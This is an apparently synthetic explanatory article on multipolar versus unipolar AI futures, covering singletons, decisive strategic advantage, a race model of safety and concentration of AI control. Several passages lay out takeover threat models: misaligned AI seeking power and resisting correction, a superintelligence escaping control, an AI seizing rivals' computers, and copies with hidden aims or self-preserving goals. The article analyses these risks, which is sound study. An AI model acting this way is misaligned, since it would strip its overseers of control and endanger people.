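# Multipolar AI scenarios: many developers before powerful AI, and many centres of power after it

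## Takeoff, decisive advantage and the meaning of "multipolar"

A multipolar AI scenario is a future in which powerful artificial intelligence has arrived and no single AI, company or state controls the outcome. In a unipolar scenario, one of them does. The distinction matters because a world under one power and a world with several can go wrong in different ways. Many companies and governments now compete to build AI, but we can't infer the number of later powers from the number of competitors today. Many competitors could give way to one power, and a few competitors could give way to many powers. Explaining why requires some vocabulary, most of which comes from a small group of philosophers and AI researchers.

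Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because it is defined by its effects, a collection of specialised systems could qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence greatly exceeds people in nearly all such work. Developers are the companies, laboratories and state projects that build the most advanced systems.

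An AI is aligned if it pursues what people intend and value, and misaligned if it pursues something else. A misaligned AI can still be very good at planning. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) worries about this combination because power helps with almost any objective, which gives a capable planner a reason to gain and keep it. If the planner's objective is faulty, it also has a reason to work against the people who would correct that objective.

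### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A two-year takeoff is moderate on this scale, though it might feel fast to people living through it.

Carlsmith distinguishes several properties of takeoffs, besides length, that people often conflate. A takeoff is discontinuous if it goes much faster than one would have predicted by extrapolating from earlier progress. It is concentrated if it leaves one actor, possibly a misaligned AI, with much more powerful AI-based capabilities than anyone else. An intelligence explosion is explosive growth in ability from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI. Recursive self-improvement is the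 special case in which a particular system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to do so again.

A takeoff can have some of these properties without the rest. It can be fast and still continue the earlier trend, with no developer far ahead. It can also be fast without any feedback loop. If a great deal of computing hardware already exists when researchers find the algorithm they were missing, ability may jump as soon as they run it on the available machines. Bostrom calls this situation a hardware overhang. Feedback loops can also die out. Only concentration concerns who holds power at the end, so the speed of a takeoff does not by itself determine how many powers emerge. A takeoff is multipolar if two or more powers rise together.

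### Polarity among states and among AIs

The term "multipolar" comes from the study of international relations, where polarity is the distribution of power among states. A system is unipolar if one state is far more powerful than any other, bipolar if two states are far more powerful than the rest, and multipolar if three or more have similar amounts of power. The Cold War is the usual example of a bipolar system, and the 1990s, when the United States was the only superpower, are the usual example of a unipolar one. After the Napoleonic Wars, the great powers of Europe formed a fairly peaceful multipolar system and met regularly to settle their affairs.

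The term "multipolar" comes from international relations, where scholars disagree about which number of great powers is most stable. Kenneth Waltz held that it is two, because each watches the other closely and responds to any gain at once. William Wohlforth argues for one, because no other state can then hope to challenge the leader. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer favoured many. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that the statistical link between polarity of any kind and conflict is weak.

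Writers on AI usually count two centres of power as multipolar instead of treating "bipolar" as a separate category. The polarity entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes this looser use, in which "multipolar" means anything that is not unipolar, and cites Bostrom's book for it. The philosopher Goldstein makes the same distinction in a draft on what he calls the polarity problem. He calls an outcome unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar if several shape it through cooperation or conflict.

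The second and more important difference is that the standard for unipolarity is stricter in discussions of AI. Among states, a unipolar power is one that the others cannot balance, even together, but it need not be able to tell them what to do. In discussions of AI, a pole is an AI, or a human actor equipped with AI, that sets its own course and that no other actor can overrule. A world is therefore unipolar only if one actor can overrule all the others. By this test the world of the 1990s had several poles, since the United States could not overrule Russia or China, both of which had nuclear weapons. A unipolar outcome in the AI sense would be much more extreme than American primacy ever was, and it has never existed on a global scale.

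### The singleton

The usual name for that condition, "singleton", is older than the talk of poles. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. An empire that taxed the whole earth but might fall to a revolt would have only the second of these powers.

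Whether something counts as a singleton also depends on which other powers are close enough to affect it. A government of the whole earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were near enough to interfere. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine strong enough that nothing else could thwart its plans. He also allows for singletons without a ruler. All advanced cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values, and would then count together as one agency in his broad sense. A moral code that enforces itself could also be a singleton. Suppose the code tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents follow it and can check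 who else does, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread until it is universal. It would then be a singleton if it were detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world.

A singleton can also contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and the agents living under it might hardly notice it from day to day. Counting the agents in a world, human or artificial, therefore does not show whether it has one pole or many.

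All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom's case for wanting a good one rests on that ability. A singleton could end arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows. It could prevent a race to colonise space, which a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts would otherwise burn up resources that everyone might have shared. It could also restrain evolutionary pressures that would otherwise favour whatever reproduces fastest. The case against a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a single state ruins its economy, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and reformers can learn from its more successful neighbours. People under a bad singleton would have no neighbouring society to flee to or learn from.

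Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. This trend is weaker evidence than it may look, because the units have grown but there has always been more than one at the top. He also argues that surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to form, although cryptography might make some kinds harder. The technologies that make a singleton easier to form might also make it permanent, so a multipolar world that became a singleton might never be multipolar again.

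### Decisive strategic advantage

In 2008, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly debated whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world and so create a singleton. Six years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the argument its central term, "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination.

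The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is high and changes over time. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party has to be safe from attack both now and later. An AI that wrecked civilisation but was destroyed in the attempt would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, though the catastrophe would be just as large.

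In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2018), Koichi Takahashi of the Japanese research institute RIKEN offers a more exact version, which requires the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. He argues that a slight edge in intelligence will not provide this, because an agent must predict its rivals' moves to stay ahead of them, and the computation this takes often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If predicting each further step doubled the work, an agent with a thousand times its rival's computing power could predict only about ten steps further. The leader would therefore need to be ahead by orders of magnitude. He accepts, however, that an agent with a large lead gained by luck might make it permanent before the others could catch up.

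Historical examples of a decisive advantage are hard to find. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014) opened an online discussion of the concept, in which one participant proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, by advising one side in a human war. Participants also discussed whether the United States could have used its few nuclear bombs, while it had a monopoly on them after 1945, to subdue the Soviet Union and then everyone else. A sceptic pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to the loss of some cities by overrunning Europe.

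Grace wrote of the nuclear case that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have had great difficulty doing so. This matters for AI because a technology can give a country an advantage without giving one to the laboratory that built it. A country might also choose not to use its advantage. Another participant supposed, for the sake of argument, that an attack had offered even odds of world supremacy or destruction, and thought that the American government would probably have declined the gamble. An AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

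### What a multipolar scenario is

Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made "multipolar scenario" a standard term. In it, Bostrom describes "a post-transition society with multiple competing superintelligent agencies" and asks, among other things, what would happen to wages and population. He remarks that such a world is harder to foresee than a singleton, because one has to know how the agents would interact as well as their goals. The short definition in common use is a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. It appears in *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place. Taken literally, this definition would include a future in which AI never becomes powerful. Bostrom's wording excludes that future, because it requires the transition to powerful AI to have already happened.

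Some writers require more than a large number of AI systems for a scenario to count as multipolar. In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), the systems must have different goals, each must hold only part of the power to decide and act, and none may be able to destroy or control another. The situation must also last for a significant time, though not forever. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) likewise describes a fairly stable balance among AIs that partly compete and partly cooperate, and contrasts it with a world dominated by one AI.

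Including stability in the definition of "multipolar" assumes a lot, since whether several poles would last is one of the main points in dispute. Takahashi does better by asking what keeps a singleton from forming. In his multipolar scenario, a singleton is technically possible, but treaties, politics or interactions among the AIs prevent it. In what he calls the ecosystem scenario, AI abilities reach a limit before any agent can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and many AIs depend on one another in a network that, like the power grid, nobody can switch off. The two worlds might look alike for years, but the first has several poles only as long as the restraints hold, while an attempt at domination in the second would fail even without them.

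These definitions leave open whether people do well and whether any of the poles is human. Carlsmith objects to the common assumption that the main danger is a single misaligned AI that comes to rule the world. He is concerned that nearly all people could permanently lose power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human being or institution rules it. If nearly all of the most capable AI systems sought power in misaligned ways and drove most scientific and economic growth, he would think the human position tenuous however the takeoff had gone. The number of poles could still affect people's chances. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned system might have to contend with other misaligned systems as well as with human opposition, and that people might have trustworthy AI on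 their side by then. But the misaligned systems might also cooperate with one another, and he does not claim to know whether they would.

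## Many developers before, many centres of power after

A scenario is multipolar if there are several poles, or centres of power, during and after takeoff. A crowded AI industry today, before powerful AI exists, is therefore not yet a multipolar scenario, although people sometimes call it one.

### Two counts

The number of poles can depend on when they are counted, even if the contenders stay the same. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, divides the rivalry between the United States and China into four phases. In the first, both states pursue AGI; in the second, one is on the cusp of it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. Someone who looked only at the third phase might conclude that the world had one pole for good. The report also warns that the phases might blur together if nobody can observe the moment when AGI emerges,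 so the line between "before" and "after" may be hard to draw at the time. Even after AGI emerges, a world that has two poles at first may later have one.

Developers and poles are also different units. Twenty laboratories under a government that can command all of them make up at most one pole. A state that builds no AI could be a pole if it bought enough from others. A developer could also build the AI that rules the world without ruling anything itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state with a decisive advantage might put itself at the top of a world that now has no ruler, but that a superintelligence that escaped control might take that place instead. In that case, even the country that won the race would lose its power.

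Mergers, licensing rules, subsidies and the price of computing hardware affect the number of developers, while conquest, treaties and the sharing of AI systems affect the number of poles. If two laboratories in one country merge just before powerful AI arrives, there is one fewer developer, but the number of poles may stay the same, since the same government could have overruled both. The essay *Paths to singleton* describes humanity's present situation as a multipolar arrangement that may be unstable. That arrangement is older than any AI laboratory, and we can infer little about its stability from the number of laboratories.

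### Four combinations

Each count can be low or high, and the table has a story for each of the four combinations. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

| | One pole afterwards | Several poles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **One developer before** | A government gathers its best researchers in a secret project, which builds a superintelligence years before anyone else could. The government uses it to disable every other state's weapons and AI research. | A company builds the first powerful AI alone and publishes the weights. Several governments soon run their own copies, and none can overrule the others. |
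| **Many developers before** | Ten companies are almost level until one finds a method that greatly improves its AI within a month. That AI takes over the other nine companies' computers, and no one can stop it afterwards. | Laboratories in the United States and China build powerful AI within weeks of each other. Each country secures its systems before the other can attack them. |

Two of these stories are much easier to think of than the others, because the number of poles matches the number of developers. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, includes an example of each among its eight scenarios. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development of AGI strengthens rivals of the United States, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States, and other countries trail behind. But if the comparison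 with the 1990s is exact, this second scenario also has several poles, since American primacy in that decade fell short of unipolarity in the AI sense. A third scenario, "The Corked Bottle", falls outside the table because the world halts the development of AGI.

In some scenarios with a single developer, whether several poles emerge depends on what that developer decides. *AGI and World Government*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a very fast intelligence explosion in which the first project to build AGI determines what happens next. The project might give power back by publishing its models or by handing the weights to political leaders. Publishing the models might create several poles, but handing the weights to a single government might only change which actor is the one pole.

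### Two arguments with a missing premise

People who are optimistic about competition sometimes argue that many laboratories compete, so no one will dominate. Written out with the premise it needs, the argument is:

1. Many laboratories are competing to build powerful AI.
2. When powerful AI arrives, at least two actors will have enough of it, soon enough, to prevent each other from taking control, and they will remain able to do so.
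3. Therefore, no one will dominate.

The argument is invalid without line 2, which people tend to leave out. Line 1 has plenty of support. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists laboratories, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities among the independent actors in AI development, and adds that their number is growing and none of them can coordinate the rest alone. But this is a claim about what actors can do now, and powerful AI might let one of them overrule the rest.

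Having more laboratories makes line 2 more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Three laboratories might be enough if they finish within a week of one another. If the leader finishes three years before the rest, even a hundred might not be. Line 2 would also fail if one government took control of every laboratory that mattered, or if the initial poles later merged.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more cautious about this step in their draft on the polarity problem. They begin with two AGIs, by which they mean systems that plan strategically and seek power, and then allow for more. Because many companies are working on AI, they think three or more AGIs could be at large within a short time of one another and have to deal with each other as partners or rivals. They present this as a possibility that depends on timing. When they argue that more AGIs would make a unipolar outcome less likely, they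 are counting systems that already exist and can act on their own. A company that never finished its AGI, or finished it after another had taken control, would not add to that count.

The opposite argument is that one project leads, so one power will rule. It needs a longer premise:

1. One project is ahead of all the others.
2. The project will keep its lead until powerful AI arrives, and whoever controls the result will be able and willing to use it to overrule everyone else before they can prevent this.
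3. Therefore, one power will rule.

President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, sums up this argument. It equates reaching powerful AI first with winning the wider contest between states. Rendall and colleagues accept that at most one party could win the race, but there may be no winner, and they think people might lose control of the result altogether.

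Each part of line 2 could be false. First, a lead may not last. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Those who lead in discovery may also not lead in application. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* gives the example of nuclear fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in 1938, although nobody had an atomic bomb until July 1945. Hahn and Strassmann worked in Berlin, but the United States built the bomb.

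Having a technology also does not give its owner control over everyone else. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence. The AGI would need to perform particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes the conversion might not work at all. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could easily get past the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, a state could be far behind in AI and still be a pole. But it is hard to be confident about this. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

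The last part is willingness, which depends on who or what is in charge at the time, as the American nuclear monopoly suggested.

Despite these gaps in the arguments, competition may well keep anyone from dominating, or a leader may well end up ruling. Settling the question would require evidence about how far apart the developers are when powerful AI arrives and what the leader can do with its lead. Counting laboratories gives only indirect evidence about this.

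### A race with many teams and one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple mathematical model in which any number of developers compete and exactly one wins. The paper uses the model to study how competition affects safety, but the model is also a clear counterexample to the argument that many laboratories before powerful AI will lead to many centres of power after it.

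There are *n* teams, each with a capability *c* that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. Since precautions slow a team down, its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team still counts as the winner if its AI causes a disaster.

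The maximum *μ* measures how important skill is compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by taking risks, but when it is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilful one.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

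Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team gains *e* when the working AI is its own. The team's expected loss is *ε*/*n*, because it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway and its AI is now riskier. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams.

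If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the equilibrium safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more precautions because they are likely to win anyway, and the most capable team always wins.

If every team's capability is public, the race depends on the gap *Δ* between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up has to lower its own safety level to *s* − *Δ*, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. A leader with a small gap is therefore under great pressure to cut safety, even though it is going to win.

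With *μ* set to 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in every row, and lower enmity makes it less likely. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as a case of dangerous information, since teams that know their position can tell when cutting corners will benefit them.

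Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five. But at *μ* = 3, where the danger with two teams is already greater, the chance rises from about 8% to about 17%.

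The scoring rule guarantees a single winner even when there are many developers. However many teams compete, one has the highest score, and its AI decides what everyone gets. The model cannot be used to estimate how often real races end this way, because it stops when the first AI is built, before any other team can build a second AI that might limit the first one's power. *AI race*, an entry on the EA Forum, describes the model as fitting any technology that gives the first team a disproportionate share of the benefits. Such a share could still leave the other teams with enough to remain independent.

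The model also suggests that beliefs about polarity affect the race. Teams skimp on safety because winning is much better for them than losing. If they expected the runner-up to do nearly as well as the winner, they would have less reason to hurry. A widespread belief that one power will rule could therefore make the race more dangerous even if the belief is false. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment to a game model of the race, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of the technology.

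### Why the two counts tend to rise together

The number of developers still matters to the number of poles, because more entrants tend to mean a closer finish. In the race model, the average gap between the best of *n* teams and the runner-up is *μ*/(*n* + 1). With two teams that is a third of the whole range of capability, with five it is a sixth, and with twenty it is less than a twentieth.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a similar argument about time. As more projects try to build AGI, the gaps in capability between them shrink, so the leader has less time without a serious rival. If several projects succeed, anyone who wants sole control also has more opponents to defeat. But if capability improves in unpredictable jumps, the first project to make a jump may stay far ahead for a long time, however many others are trying.

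Some of the correlation may have a common cause, which is that the technology is easy to build. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* discusses Bostrom's suggestion that a small team, or even one person, might be able to build a self-improving AI if doing so required only a few basic insights. In that case many groups would try, and a leader would have trouble finding and stopping them all, so there would be many developers and probably many poles. If this is the main cause of the correlation, a government could not create more poles simply by paying for more laboratories, because that would add developers without making the technology any easier for followers to build.

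The two are also easy to confuse because we can count developers now but can't yet count the centres of power that will exist after powerful AI, so people naturally use the first number as a substitute for the second.

### Different dangers and conflicting remedies

Before powerful AI arrives, the main danger of competition is that developers who fear being beaten may rush and skip safety work. The result may be a misaligned AI, regardless of how many centres of power there are. Afterwards, several centres of power might fight one another, one might dominate the rest, or AIs might displace people from power altogether.

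These dangers do not divide neatly by date, because the expectation that one power will dominate after powerful AI could cause a war before it exists. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state which feared a rival's decisive advantage might attack first, for example by striking the rival's data centres, and that competition over AI could raise the risk of war over Taiwan, which produces many of the world's advanced chips. They also see reasons for doubt, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the leading contenders both have nuclear weapons.

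Sensible precautions depend on which outcome people expect. *Paths to singleton* suggests that if one AI will make all the decisions, getting its values right may be the only problem that matters. If there will be several powerful agents, it may be more important to build institutions that keep giving them reasons to cooperate with one another and with people. Someone who assumes that having many laboratories today means having many centres of power later might therefore prepare for the wrong problem.

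Giving one developer a large lead could reduce haste but increase the danger of domination. In the race model, when capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, a leader with a gap of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. With a gap of 0.1, the chance is 90%. A large lead gives a developer room to be careful, but it may also give the developer time to take control before anyone else can resist. The model leaves out this danger, because a successful AI counts as a success whatever its owner does with it.

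Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, from the research group Forethought, considers such a merger on a very large scale. It would leave fewer Western projects to race against one another, but it is unclear whether the United States and China would race less. China might speed up its own work, or try to slow the American project, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably be better protected against theft, but China might also put more effort into stealing from it. If the American government had justified the project by the need to beat China, it might find pausing politically difficult even with a large lead.

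The same merger would also concentrate power. Forethought notes that the merged project would have no other Western projects to balance it, that it would be more closely tied to the American government, and that the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. Forethought is unsure whether centralisation would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because of this concentration of power.

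*AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that compares control of a dominant AI project to the corrupting ring in Tolkien's novels, suggests that having several projects could remove much of the concern about concentrated power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think multipolar outcomes are probably safer for people, and that more projects would make such outcomes more likely. But they do not conclude that more projects would be safer overall. More projects would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AGI, and harder to detect and disable any that was built. If the projects produced very different systems, researchers might also be unable to align them all with the same method.

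Some measures avoid this conflict because they do not depend on changing the number of developers. In the race model, less enmity always lowers the chance of disaster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend automated tools that find and repair weaknesses in software. Such tools could help a follower withstand an attack by the leader and make it harder for a misaligned AI to take power from people.

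## What counts as one centre of power

To count poles, we have to decide where one ends and the next begins. Suppose an American company trains a powerful model and licenses it to three cloud businesses, which run a million copies for ten million users in forty countries. Counting models gives one actor, counting copies gives a million, and counting companies, users or states gives other totals. All these totals are accurate, but most of them are not the number of poles.

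A pole, or centre of power, is an actor that sets its own course and that no other actor can overrule. A copy of an AI that does whatever its user asks is therefore not a pole. The user can also be overruled, because the cloud provider can close the user's account, the company that licenses the AI can withdraw the licence, and the American government may be able to give orders to them all. To find the poles, we have to follow each chain of command to an actor that nobody can overrule. Chains that look separate may end at the same actor. For example, users in Brazil and Japan might both depend on a decision in Washington, unless their own governments could resist it.

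### Hard cases

A million copies of one model make up at most one centre of power if they all obey the same owner. If they stop obeying anyone, the count depends on their goals. Copies that share a goal for the world can pursue it as a group, because the goal doesn't depend on which copy achieves it. But identical copies can also have goals about themselves. If each copy aims to keep itself running and there isn't enough hardware for all of them, their goals conflict even though their weights are the same. Philosophers call such preferences indexical, because the word "me" refers to whoever uses it.

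Even a million rival copies of an AI might not be a million centres of power. If they were evenly matched, no copy could overrule any other, but the rest together could easily overrule any one of them. Whether the rest count as one actor depends on whether they can cooperate long enough to act. We make the same judgement when we call a country one power although its citizens have different aims.

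Two rival governments might use the same model. If both rent it from a company in one of the two countries, the other government can use it only with its rival's permission. Its nuclear weapons might still make that second government a pole, but its AI would not. If each government has the weights and enough hardware to run them, neither can switch off the other's AI, and there are two evenly matched poles, provided the copies obey the governments running them. If the model had acquired a hidden aim in training, both governments would be relying on an AI that was pursuing that aim, and the two apparent poles might be a single AI working on both sides.

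Two companies under one government are at most one pole if the government can command them both. Fierce competition between them is weak evidence that it can't, since, as Forethought points out, even teams inside a single merged project might race against each other. A law that allows the government to nationalise the companies is some evidence that it can command them. But if the companies' AI could defeat the police and the army, the government couldn't enforce that law, and the companies might be the poles. It may not be clear which is true until a company and its government disagree about something important.

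Several AIs with the same goals are harder to classify. Suppose two companies independently train AIs with exactly the same goals, each strong enough to fight off the other. Neither AI can overrule the other, which suggests two centres of power. But neither has any reason to try, and everyone else faces two AIs pursuing the same plan. Bostrom would count them as one, at least in the broad sense of agency in which cultures with the same values form one agent. The AIs also seem to share a course rather than each having its own. However, they would need to agree about facts as well as goals. If both want to prevent war, but one thinks disarmament prevents wars and the other thinks it causes them, they may work against each other.

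### Three kinds of concentration

People who disagree about how concentrated AI is are often counting different things. The AI researcher Richard Ngo prefers to classify takeoffs by how concentrated they are rather than by how fast they are. His spectrum runs from takeoff within one organisation in one country to takeoff across many organisations and countries. Concentration is more closely related to polarity than speed is, but organisations and countries are different units. It isn't clear whether ten companies in one country are more distributed than two companies in two countries, because the ten companies may form fewer poles.

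Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, agrees with Ngo that concentration is important but thinks the term should be split into three kinds. Development is concentrated if a few actors build most of the leading models, which could be measured by their share of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. Provision is concentrated if a few actors host the models and sell access to them. Control is concentrated if a few actors decide what the AIs do. Control could range from every major system obeying the American president to billions of users each directing AI for their own purposes, or billions of AIs each pursuing separate aims.

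Each kind can change while the other two stay the same. The table starts from a world where all three are concentrated, then spreads them out one at a time.

| What is spread out | Who builds the models | Who hosts them | Who decides what they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One laboratory | One cloud company | One ministry |
| Development | Ten laboratories | One cloud company | One ministry |
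| Provision | One laboratory | Thirty cloud companies | One ministry, whose orders all the hosts must carry out |
| Control | One laboratory | One cloud company | Millions of customers |

In October 2024, Barnett thought that AI development was becoming concentrated and that provision was probably consolidating too, but that control remained fairly diffuse. An observer could therefore accurately call the industry highly concentrated or highly decentralised, depending on which of the three they meant.

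Control is the closest of the three to polarity, but the two differ. The millions of customers in the table have a lot of influence over what AI does day to day. None of them is a pole, because the company that hosts the model can cut any of them off.

Policies can also affect one kind of concentration without affecting the others. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and preserving many parties' access to frontier AI. Neither measure requires new developers. Spreading data centres mainly affects provision, and broad access mainly affects control. Spreading data centres would probably do more to create additional poles, because a government can seize a data centre on its own territory, though it would also need the model weights. Customers keep their access only as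 long as the supplier allows it.

A reader of Barnett's post objected that concentration of control depends on the other two kinds, concentration of development and of provision. The reader argued that whoever dominates either one can cut everyone else off during takeoff, and expected this to happen. On this view, control must be diffuse if development and provision both are.

Barnett replied that people who rent something can have practical control over it. Amazon has the final say over the servers it rents out, but it lets customers run more or less what they like. It needs their money and could not use all the servers itself. Law might also protect users of AI, as it protects the owner of a bank account from the bank. The AIs might also resist a host that tried to break its agreements.

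These are good reasons to expect hosts not to interfere with their customers in ordinary times, but they may not hold during a takeoff. A company whose AI was about to give it a decisive strategic advantage would need its customers' money much less. And a bank respects its customers' accounts partly because a court can overrule it. If a court can also overrule an AI company, the centre of power is the state that enforces the court's decision.

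But the reader was wrong to think that diffuse development and provision guarantee diffuse control, since one government might command all the laboratories and hosts. Barnett also accepts that users may seem to be in control when a company, or a government with the power to nationalise it, could have taken over all along. He regards this as a mistake about who has control, which leaves the three categories intact. That seems right, but it means we can't measure how concentrated control is just by seeing who normally gives the orders.

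### Users' control and a unified takeover

Barnett uses his distinction to question a common fear about misaligned AI, that all the powerful AIs might in effect merge into one agent and seize control of the world. He argues that this would require concentrated control, and that having only a few developers or hosts is not enough. If many users give AIs different tasks and fine-tune them (train them further) for particular purposes, the AIs are less likely to unite behind a single objective.

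The problem with this argument is that users control AIs only while the AIs obey them, which the AIs would not do in a takeover. An AI that drafts contracts for a lawyer in Lagos and checks bridge designs for an engineer in Lima could have the same ultimate aim in both places, just as two employees with different duties can belong to the same conspiracy. AIs that reliably do what their users want will not take over on their own initiative, even if there are very few users, but if AIs are not reliable in this way, their users have less control than they think.

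Part of Barnett's argument still holds despite this objection. Fine-tuning might change an AI's goals as well as its behaviour. AIs fine-tuned by different users might then pursue different goals once they stopped obeying, which would make a unified takeover less likely. This protection would come from the differences between the AIs' goals and would not require users to remain in control. Whether fine-tuning changes AIs' goals in this way therefore matters more than how many people are giving instructions.

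### Many systems that behave like one

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses "homogeneity" to mean how similar AI systems are to one another, and he is most concerned with whether they are equally aligned. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, lists homogeneity and polarity as separate features of a takeoff. One company could build many very different AIs, and many countries could build nearly identical ones. Hubinger thinks it quite plausible that takeoff will be slow and multipolar, with AIs that still have basically the same structure and alignment.

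Part of his argument is that training the first advanced AI will probably take far more computing power than running it, so its developer will be able to run many copies. Adapting those copies to new tasks will make more sense than training a new system for each one. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license the same AI than to build a competitor. Some will build their own anyway, such as a state that doesn't want to depend on another state's AI for its security. But because a failed training run would be very expensive, they are likely to copy a method that has already worked.

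Similarity might also persist from one generation to the next. If developers use an AI to help build its successor, or train the old model further to make the new one, the successor may inherit the old model's alignment or its faults. Less cautious groups will eventually be able to afford an AI as good as the first one, but Hubinger expects the best systems to be far ahead of theirs by then.

Military history gives this some support. Rival air forces usually fly similar fighter planes, and armies with very different equipment have mostly met when distant peoples first came into contact. Perhaps very different designs are rarely evenly matched, so everyone soon drops the worse one. But similar planes have often fought each other, so this is evidence of similar designs, not common purposes.

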